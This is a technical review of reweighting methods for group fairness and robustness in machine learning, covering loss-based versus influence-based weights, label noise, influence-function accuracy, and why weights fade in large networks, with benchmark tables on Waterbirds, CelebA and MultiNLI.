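An example's loss determines the size of its error q − y but not the sign, and it doesn't show whether the example's features are similar to those of the worst-off group's examples. Loss and influence therefore tend to agree when the badly fitted examples resemble the worst-off group's examples and the model makes the same kind of mistake on both. In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background misclassifies many of the waterbirds shown on land as landbirds, and relying more on the bird would help it with all of them.

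An outlier can have a high loss and a large gradient but a score near zero if its features have almost nothing in common with those of the target examples. A wrong label instead reverses the sign of the error, as with the earlier example of a creditworthy woman whom the bank lists as a defaulter. Suppose nine other women have the same details but correct records, and the model gives each of the ten an 80% chance of repaying. The loss is 0.22 for each correct record and 1.61 for the wrong one.

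The errors are −0.2 for the correct records and +0.8 for the wrong one. If the target consists of correct records like these, and the inner product of the features is 1, each correct record scores 0.04 and the wrong one scores −0.16. A method that sets negative scores to zero would give the wrong record no weight.

The result depends on the target. IRW targets the examples with the highest losses, which here, with α at 10%, means the wrong record itself. That record then scores 0.64 and each correct record scores −0.16, so IRW would train only on the wrong label. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem because their validation set has correct labels, but Li and Liu's validation labels may share the biases of the training data.

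### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 30% of the training labels at random and tested two methods that rely on losses. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high average loss, while AFR gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains the last layer. A third method, KNN-RAD, first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar examples.

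The paper's own method, POTER, does not use losses. It gives more weight to a training example if its features are close to those of minority-group examples with the same label in a clean validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, first without added noise and then with 30% of labels flipped.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 52.2 | 89.3 / 54.8 |
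| AFR | 88.3 / 52.9 | 80.9 / 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 / 85.3 | 90.4 / 78.2 |

These results show that a clean reference set can help a great deal. They are weaker evidence that the other methods failed because they rely on loss. The test with flipped labels did not include ordinary training, which might also have lost accuracy, and group DRO gives every member of a group the same weight, so it doesn't single out mislabelled individuals.

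In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) found that the loss-based method *Just Train Twice* and two methods that use relative loss performed worse than ordinary training once some labels were wrong. The methods' scores for correctly labelled minority examples overlapped with those for mislabelled majority examples. Cleaning the data first did not solve the problem. In one test, most cleaning methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels but also removed valuable minority examples.

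Ahn and Yun instead weight examples by how uncertain a biased model is about them. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the recorded label, and they deal with wrong labels afterwards. On coloured digits with 10% wrong labels, their method reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that methods for finding and amplifying minority examples also amplified examples that an attacker had planted to corrupt the model. In one case, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. Defences that removed planted examples also removed minority ones, which in one case lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%.

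*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), however, reports that giving more weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones, even when 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong. The paper's explanation is that mislabeled examples have erratic losses during training, while underrepresented examples have consistently high ones. The tests measured performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, not differences between groups. A method such as *Just Train Twice* also couldn't benefit from the way losses change during training, because it selects its examples only once.

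### Discarding the highest losses

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) keeps loss-based weighting, but in each batch it first drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses. It then applies DRO or CVaR to the rest. In the earlier table, dropping one example would remove A and leave B with the highest loss. That is a good choice here, but the method would drop A even if it were a correctly labelled member of the worst-off group.

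To test whether outliers caused DRO's poor results, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, removed the 200 with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. On the original data, DRO and CVaR were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. After the removals, both performed well and were stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them much worse again but hardly affected ordinary training.

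The flipped labels are strong evidence that DRO and CVaR are sensitive to noise. The removals are harder to interpret because they took out a fifth of the data, and outcomes in COMPAS are so hard to predict that many of the people removed probably had correct labels but behaved unexpectedly.

The table shows worst-group accuracy as a percentage. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose α, ε and the final model.

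| | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved every result, but some of the gains were small compared with the uncertainty. The largest gain was almost 6 points, for CVaR on CelebA. On COMPAS, both versions beat ordinary training by less than half a point.

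Choosing ε is difficult when the worst-off group is small. On CelebA, the best value was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered worst-group accuracy. The smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so an ε of 1% would discard more examples than the whole group contains. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the CVaR that DORO minimises, and the other is

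(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With α at 0.8% and ε at 0.5%, this is about 27σ, which is too high to be much of a guarantee for such a small group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers.

Outliers and members of a small group can both have high losses, but the direction of their gradients may help to separate them. Members of a minority group can form a cluster of their own, while an outlier has few close neighbours. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraSP, a clustering method that relies on this difference.

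## How accurately influence functions predict the effect of new weights

Influence-based weighting relies on a prediction of how the model would behave if it were trained with different weights, and its weights can be no better than that prediction. Loss-based weighting uses losses that training has already computed and makes no such prediction. It therefore avoids prediction errors, but its effect on a fairness gap is unknown until someone trains the model and measures it.

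### Changing many weights at once

The influence formula is exact only for very small changes in weight, but a fairness method may remove hundreds of examples together. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well the formula predicts the effect of removing groups of examples. They trained regularised logistic regression on five data sets, for tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. From each data set they drew 1,700 subsets, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each subset. They mostly chose examples that had something in common, such as similar features or a large influence on the same test case, to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible.

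The subsets ranked in nearly the same order by predicted effect as by actual effect, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones). But the predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small. That matters little for a method that only chooses which examples to remove, but Li and Liu's method also calculates how much weight to remove, so it could remove too much. However, the predictions were not reliably too small when a removal lowered the loss on a test case, so they may not be too small for removals meant to lower a fairness gap.

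The error is easiest to calculate when the removed examples are all copies of one another. Suppose each copy supplies a share h of the training loss's curvature in the direction in which it pulls the model. If a method removes k copies, Koh and colleagues' analysis gives

actual change ≈ predicted change / (1 − kh)

For the mean of n numbers, h is 1/n, which gives the same errors as in the earlier examples. If h is 1.5%, removing ten copies has about 1.2 times the predicted effect, and removing 50 has four times. The error is largest when few similar examples remain, which might happen if a method deleted most of one kind of record from a small group.

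The correction uses the curvature of the remaining data. It needs a new inverse Hessian for every subset, so it is too slow for a search over many subsets, but one could use it to check the final choice. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and this more accurate one had opposite signs, so the high correlations may not hold on other data.

Their tests measured predictions and losses, not gaps between groups. A gap is the difference between two averages, so an error that is modest for each average can be large for the gap. Suppose the formula predicts that new weights will lower the average loss by 0.10 in group A and by 0.12 in the worse-off group B, so the gap should narrow by 0.02. If the loss in group B falls as predicted but the loss in group A falls by 0.13, the gap widens by 0.01.

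### Deep networks

The influence formula assumes that the training loss is convex and the model is at its minimum, but deep networks usually meet neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the results of removing single examples and continuing training. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it.

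Influence functions were mostly less accurate for larger networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has millions. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.69 for the smallest network to 0.36 for ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss, and most were lower for an image with a median loss. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had a higher correlation without weight decay.

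On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But the comparison was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through the same data, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68. Removing a single photograph could easily have a smaller effect than that.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

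- Starting point: the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas a network that starts again from scratch may settle in a different minimum.
- Damping: the constant that researchers add to the Hessian to make it invertible also keeps the estimate close to the old parameters.
- Unfinished training: most networks stop before they reach a minimum, so retraining changes them partly because they train for longer.
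- Linear estimate: the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Approximate inverse: for a large network, researchers can only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

In networks for several kinds of task, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. The table shows correlations between the influence estimates and actual changes in test loss on MNIST. The last column uses a local update instead of retraining. This update removes the effect of an example while keeping the network's predictions and parameters close to what they were.

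| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained model | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples per network, one at a time, so the individual correlations are imprecise. But the estimates still matched the local update much better than they matched retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that predicting the local update is good enough for uses such as finding mislabelled examples.

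Influence functions don't predict the effect of new weights accurately enough for a fairness method that retrains a whole network with those weights. The mismatch between the predicted effect and the result of retraining doesn't affect Sattigeri and colleagues' method, which never retrains the model.

Many influence-based fairness methods avoid the problem by using logistic regression or by retraining only a network's last layer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* adds a penalty on large parameters, which gives the last layer's training loss a single minimum, and uses the exact Hessian. It also recalculates the influence scores as the weights change, so each linear estimate covers only a small change. The scores still leave out any effect an example would have had on the earlier layers.

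### Following the whole training run

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Newer methods can be much more accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do without the assumption that training has reached a minimum, and instead trace the effect of each weight through the whole training run. With plain gradient descent, step t changes the parameters to

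θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − s Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(θₜ)

where s is the step size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, and the sum covers the examples in that step's batch. The calculation starts from D, the gradient of the target quantity f at the final parameters. It then goes through the training steps from last to first, and at each one it

1. adds −s Dᵀgᵢ(θₜ) to the influence of every example i in the batch, and
2. replaces D with D − s HₜD, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's weighted loss.

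The last training step contributes the negative of a one-step score, multiplied by the step size. Earlier steps contribute in the same way, except that D now accounts for how later steps change their effect. The total is the exact rate at which f changes with each example's weight in that training run. The calculation needs no inverse Hessian and uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which handled models with up to two billion parameters.

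Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10 and predicted the resulting losses on test images. The rank correlation between the predicted losses and the losses after retraining was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions are linear in the example weights, so they became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%.

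In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. The correlation was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a small language model that they fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. They chose all the removed examples at random. Fairness methods choose examples that push the model in the same direction, which changes it more, so their estimates could be less accurate than these figures suggest.

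The method also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights must not make the influence scores jump. Standard training often isn't smooth, and finding a version that is can take work. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, D grew by at least 0.4% per step, enough to multiply it by about 10⁵³, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth of D gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. In a larger model, scores for windows of 100 steps had correlations between 0.86 and 0.99.

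Lee and colleagues also found that the rankings of individual examples were almost uncorrelated between runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (the correlation was at most 0.09). Only differences between broad kinds of training data were consistent. A fairness method that used such scores would have to retrain with the same seed or average the scores over several runs. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging for predicting a model's average behaviour. Weights that work for only one seed would also be of little use the next time someone updates the model.

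On the same short windows, the inner products of gradients from a single saved copy of the model had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. This is evidence against methods that calculate one-step scores once and keep using them. It is weaker evidence against IRW's batch version, which uses each score for only one step.

Results for larger language models are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple text matching does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

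### Smooth substitutes for rates

Even an exact influence score may not correctly predict the change in the decision rate, because it describes a smooth substitute, such as the average loss. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is at least 50%. Raising one creditworthy woman's estimated probability from 1% to 10% lowers her loss by 2.3, but the bank still refuses her. Raising another's from 48% to 52% lowers her loss by only 0.08, but she now gets the loan. Choosing the change that most reduces the average loss would therefore favor the first, which doesn't affect the approval rate.

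Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested such choices with logistic regression on images of clothing. They calculated exactly how one training step on each example would change the model's output for a test image. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The model classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive.

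Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight, even without estimation error. A ranking checked by deleting examples may therefore be less reliable for a method that raises weights. Retraining the model and measuring the actual rates will show whether the chosen weights worked.

### Small validation groups

Influence-based methods usually measure the gap on a validation set, and some groups in it may be small. If a group has n people who would repay and the model's true positive rate for such people is p, the measured rate has a standard error, or typical random error, of

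√(p(1 − p)/n)

In the first section's loan example, group A had 50 people who would repay, and the model approved 80% of them. The standard error of that rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Group B had only 20 people who would repay, and its 60% approval rate has a standard error of 11 points.

The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors, about 12.3 points. The measured gap was 20 points, but its 95% interval runs from −4 to 44, so the true rates might be equal. Reducing the standard error of an 80% rate to one point would require 1,600 people from that group alone who would repay.

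Real validation sets can be this small. Li and Liu used one of 200 people for German Credit. Even if the two age groups had been the same size and both had true positive rates near 80%, the gap between those rates would have had a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

Better influence estimates don't solve this problem, because they would still estimate effects on the wrong gap. With thousands of weights to adjust, a method can also close the gap on the validation set by fitting noise in that set. *Just Train Twice* uses its validation labels to choose only two settings, so it has less room to overfit. A loss-based method that uses no group labels avoids the sampling error, but its users can't tell whether the gap has narrowed.

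### Computing costs

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, calculating and inverting the exact Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations. This is easy for logistic regression with 100 parameters and manageable for the last layer of a large two-class image classifier, which may have a few thousand parameters.

For a whole network, Koh and Liang solve Hv = ∇f for the vector v in one of two ways. Conjugate gradients improve v in a series of steps, each of which multiplies H by a vector. LiSSA, a cheaper method, repeats the update

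v ← ∇f + (I − H)v

with H estimated from a random sample of examples each time and rescaled so that the repetitions converge. Both take on the order of np operations if the number of steps is fixed. Bae and colleagues note that stopping LiSSA early has the same effect as extra damping. In the iris experiments of Basu and colleagues, it was only slightly less accurate than the exact inverse, but the difference was larger in deeper networks.

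Structured approximations such as EK-FAC approximate each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models, replacing the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, which is always invertible.

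| Method | Main cost beyond ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Reading off losses | almost none, since training computes them |
| One-step scores | a separate gradient for each example |
| Exact Hessian | about np² + p³ operations |
| Conjugate gradients or LiSSA | repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, then a gradient for each example |
| EK-FAC | fitting the small matrices for each layer, then a gradient for each example |
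| MAGIC | three to five times the cost of training, for each target |

Some loss-based methods also have to train a second model or an adversary.

MAGIC takes a lot of compute when researchers want to explain many predictions, because each one needs its own backward pass through training. For a single prediction on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while EK-FAC and another established method, TRAK, were 20 to 100 times slower.

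This suits fairness weighting, which has few targets. Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can handle any linear combination of predictions' losses. The difference between two groups' average losses is such a combination, so it needs only one pass, however many people are in the validation set. Li and Liu's method would need one more pass for the overall validation loss. However, the published accuracy tests used the losses on individual test examples, and gaps between groups may not be as easy to predict.

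### Manipulated scores

Influence scores can also be wrong because someone has deliberately manipulated them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a dishonest trainer who supplies the initial model from which a fairness method calculates its scores. The scores depend on more than the model's decisions, so the trainer can alter them without changing the model's accuracy. The fairness method then chooses poor weights, even if everyone who carries out the later steps is honest.

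Yadav and colleagues tested this manipulation on Li and Liu's method, using logistic regression on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. It increased the final model's demographic parity gap on all three data sets, with a maximum difference of 16%, while accuracy stayed similar. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason for suspicion. They did not test whether a dishonest trainer could defeat loss-based weighting in the same way, but losses also depend on the model that produces them.

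One defence they suggest is a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Another is to check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes. For logistic regression, an auditor with the training data can do this by checking that the gradient of the whole training objective is close to zero. The check is less useful for deep networks, because even honest trainers usually stop before reaching a minimum.

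## Whether new weights change what a large neural network learns

Even accurate influence scores would help little if a network learned much the same thing with any weights. Many large networks have enough parameters to fit every training example. Once the loss on every example is zero, the weighted average loss is also zero for any choice of weights, so the weights give no basis for choosing between perfect fits. If training always ended this way, loss-based and influence-based weighting would both produce about the same model as ordinary training.

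### Why weights can lose their effect

Many parameter settings may fit the training data perfectly, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) begins with a linear model and squared loss. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the example weights change only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every label from a given starting point. All example weights that bring the training loss to zero therefore lead to the same model.

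Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 1 and 2. Gradient descent can only produce parameters of the form (a, b, b), and of these only (1, 1, 1) fits both labels. The parameters (1, 2, 0) also fit, but gradient descent can't reach them from zero. Giving the second example ten times the weight makes b approach 1 sooner but doesn't change where it ends up.

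Classifiers usually train with logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. If the data are separable, meaning that some boundary puts every training example on the correct side, the model can always lower its loss by making its parameters larger. Let m be an example's margin, the amount by which its score favours the correct class. When m is large the loss is about e^(−m), so with a weight of w it becomes

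w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 has the same effect as taking 2.3 off the margin. As training continues, the margins keep growing, so the 2.3 matters less and less. For a linear model, the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever the weights.

Training can take many steps to approach the limit where the weights no longer affect the boundary. Suppose a positive example is at x = 1, a negative one is at x = −1, and the score is ax + b. With equal weights, the boundary lies at zero. With a weight of 10 on the positive example, b settles near 1.15 and the boundary lies at about −1.15/a, which is −0.23 when a is 5 and −0.12 when a is 10. But a grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) also found extremely slow convergence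 to this limit when they refitted the last layer of real networks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

Earlier proofs dealt with linear models and fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO and many other loss-based methods. The proof does not depend on how a method chooses its weights, so it also applies to influence-based weighting if every weight converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues also prove that, for squared loss, a sufficiently wide network makes almost the same predictions as it would after ordinary training.

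The convergence theorems assume that training continues indefinitely and that the networks are so wide that they behave almost like linear models. They also don't cover examples whose weight is permanently zero, because the model no longer has to fit them. Li and Liu's method mainly deletes examples, so the theorems don't apply to most of what it does.

The effect of the weights also depends on the loss. Zhai and colleagues point to work on losses that fall like 1/m^α, where m is the margin, instead of exponentially. With such a loss, weighting an example has the same effect as dividing its margin by a constant, and this effect doesn't fade as the margin grows.

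### What happens in real networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of ordinary training.

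On average, 82% of 17 models trained with different example weights agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models trained with the same example weights but different random seeds. This suggests that the weights mattered no more than the seed, but the comparison is uneven because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes much of the random variation.

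A penalty on large parameters restored some of the example weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the theory, because the penalty stops the margins from growing without limit and dropout doesn't. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of a penalty that seems unrelated to it. This complicates any method that calculates how much weight it needs to close a gap.

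*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of the fading effect, including for weights that a method learns together with the model.

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern with groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss.

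| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods fitted almost every training example, and group DRO brought little or no improvement on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points ahead even though both models fitted every training image, so the weights can still matter when the fit is perfect. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless say that group DRO brought little or no improvement on all three data sets.

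A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the weights then help determine which examples it fits. On CelebA with the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 40% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 93% for group DRO. Regularisation without suitable weights can therefore make results much worse for a small group. The penalty has to be unusually strong. Sagawa and colleagues used 1,000 times the usual strength for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds, and a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. The need for a strong penalty agrees with a theorem of Zhai and colleagues. They show that, for very wide networks trained with squared loss, a penalty changes the predictions little if the training loss can still become very small.

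Once training is regularised, the choice of weights matters. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time for ordinary training, for group DRO and for a simpler method that gives every group the same total weight. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with the simpler method and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal group weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others.

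### Larger networks and early training

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of the model while giving each group the same total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%, although their average accuracy was higher.

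One explanation is that training favours models that memorise few examples. In Waterbirds, a large network can classify most pictures from the background and memorise the few birds on the wrong background. It then has no training errors, so putting extra weight on those exceptions doesn't make it use the bird instead. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, so weighting them heavily forces it to learn a pattern that also works for them.

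If this is right, removing majority examples should work better than adding weight to minority ones, because a model that relies on the background would then have to memorise a larger share of the remaining data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that removal did work better. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and for the worst group. In simulations, making all groups the same size stopped larger models from doing worse than smaller ones on minority groups.

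*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) helps explain why stopping early preserves the effect of weights. It analyses a simplified network in which the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how many examples show it. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as to tell the common ones apart. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal, but the final model is the same with or without them.

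The same order of learning also appeared in a real network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and ten in each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the common classes by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The experiment used digit classes rather than demographic groups, but the same delay would make a network perform poorly on a small group if unweighted training stopped early.

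### Learning the weights for a whole network

*MAPLE*, the method of Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, looks for weights that still work after the whole network has trained on them. In each round it

1. trains a new network on the weighted examples until it converges,
2. measures the average of the highest losses on separate validation data, and
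3. adjusts the weights with one-step scores.

Zhou and colleagues argue that learning the example weights should overfit less than training the network directly on the worst-case objective, because there are fewer weights than network parameters. CIFAR-10, for instance, would need 50,000 weights, one per training image, while a fairly small modern network has 11.4 million parameters. MAPLE can also set many weights to zero, so the convergence theorems of Zhai and colleagues do not cover it.

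Zhou and colleagues' experiments with MAPLE targeted CVaR with α at 20%, which a loss-based method can minimise directly. Direct CVaR training reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, while MAPLE reached 91.7% and 88.0%. Over 100 rounds, MAPLE raised blond men's share of CelebA's total weight from less than 1% to about 20%. The difference in accuracy suggests that two methods with the same target can produce very different models. But Zhou and colleagues also measured the target on validation data and let MAPLE drop examples, so the gain may not have come from the one-step scores.

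### Refitting only the last layer

Last-layer retraining refits only the final linear layer of a network that has finished ordinary training. It relies on the idea that the network has already learned useful features, such as the shape of a bird, but gives too much importance to misleading ones, such as the background. The new layer can change how much each feature counts, though it can't add features that the network never learned.

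*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, by Rui Qiao and colleagues, combines last-layer retraining with influence-based weights. The method, GSR, sets aside a tenth of the training data and trains the network on the rest with equal weights and no group labels. It also splits a validation set with group labels in half. One half, the target set, guides the weights, and the other half decides which version of the model to keep. GSR then repeats the following steps 50 or 100 times:

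1. Fit the last layer to the held-out tenth with the current example weights and a penalty on large parameters.
2. Calculate the influence of each held-out example's weight on the loss of every group in the target set, using the exact Hessian.
3. Combine the groups' scores, with more emphasis on groups whose losses are high or have been high in earlier rounds.
4. Raise the weights of examples that lower the combined loss, lower the others, set any negative weight to zero and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

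This design avoids the conditions under which weights stop mattering. With the penalty, the best setting of the last layer depends on the weights, and the network hasn't already fitted the held-out examples. The last layer can still have enough parameters to fit them, though. On Waterbirds, it has 2,048 inputs and the held-out set has only 479 images, so the weights' effect depends heavily on the penalty. The penalty was stronger on Waterbirds than on the other three data sets.

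The two halves of the validation set have to stay separate. When Qiao and colleagues used the same images to set the weights and to choose the final model, the weights could easily overfit to them.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on each of four data sets and averaged over them. The last column shows accuracy over all test examples, also averaged over the data sets.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Overall accuracy |
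|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 87.8 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 79.1 | 87.2 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 89.7 |
| Group-balanced last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
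| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 87.9 |

GSR had the highest average worst-group accuracy, slightly above group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. GSR did especially well on the two text data sets, but on CelebA it ranked below MAPLE, group DRO and group-balanced last-layer retraining.

Despite the improvement, GSR had lower overall accuracy than ordinary training, by 3.2 points on Waterbirds, 4.4 on CelebA, 3.0 on MultiNLI and 6.2 on CivilComments. *Just Train Twice* lowered overall accuracy by almost the same amount on average, but its worst-group accuracy was about 5 points lower than GSR's.

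### Where GSR's advantage comes from

The 5-point gap between GSR and *Just Train Twice* doesn't show that influence is a better guide than loss, because the methods differ in other ways that could account for it. *Just Train Twice* retrains the whole network, while GSR retrains the last layer. *Just Train Twice* also uses group labels only to tune its settings, while GSR uses half of the labelled validation examples to calculate the example weights.

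Group-balanced last-layer retraining is a closer comparison. It refits the last layer directly on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group, so it doesn't use losses or influence to choose weights. It raised average worst-group accuracy from 60.8% to 81.5%, and GSR added only one more point. Most of the improvement over ordinary training is therefore possible without influence scores, if group labels are available. GSR had a larger lead on MetaShift, a set of pictures where cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors. GSR reached 78.2% and group-balanced retraining 71.4%, though GSR's results varied considerably between runs.

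Hill and colleagues found that most of the benefit of last-layer retraining comes from group balance. Retraining the layer on data with the same mix of groups as the training set did not improve on ordinary training, but retraining it on better-balanced data greatly raised worst-group accuracy. Since repeating an example has the same effect as raising its weight, this result is also evidence that weights can change a model when only the last layer is trained.

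A loss-based method can also supply weights for the last layer. AFR gives a held-out example a weight proportional to

e^(−γp) / (number of held-out examples with the same label)

where p is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label and γ is a setting that the user tunes. With γ = 4, an example with p at 10% gets about 25 times the weight of one with the same label and p at 90%. Hill and colleagues show that AFR works mainly because these weights bring the groups closer to balance. Comparing AFR with GSR on the same held-out data, with equal access to group labels, would be a much fairer test of the two kinds of weighting. The GSR paper's main comparison leaves AFR out.

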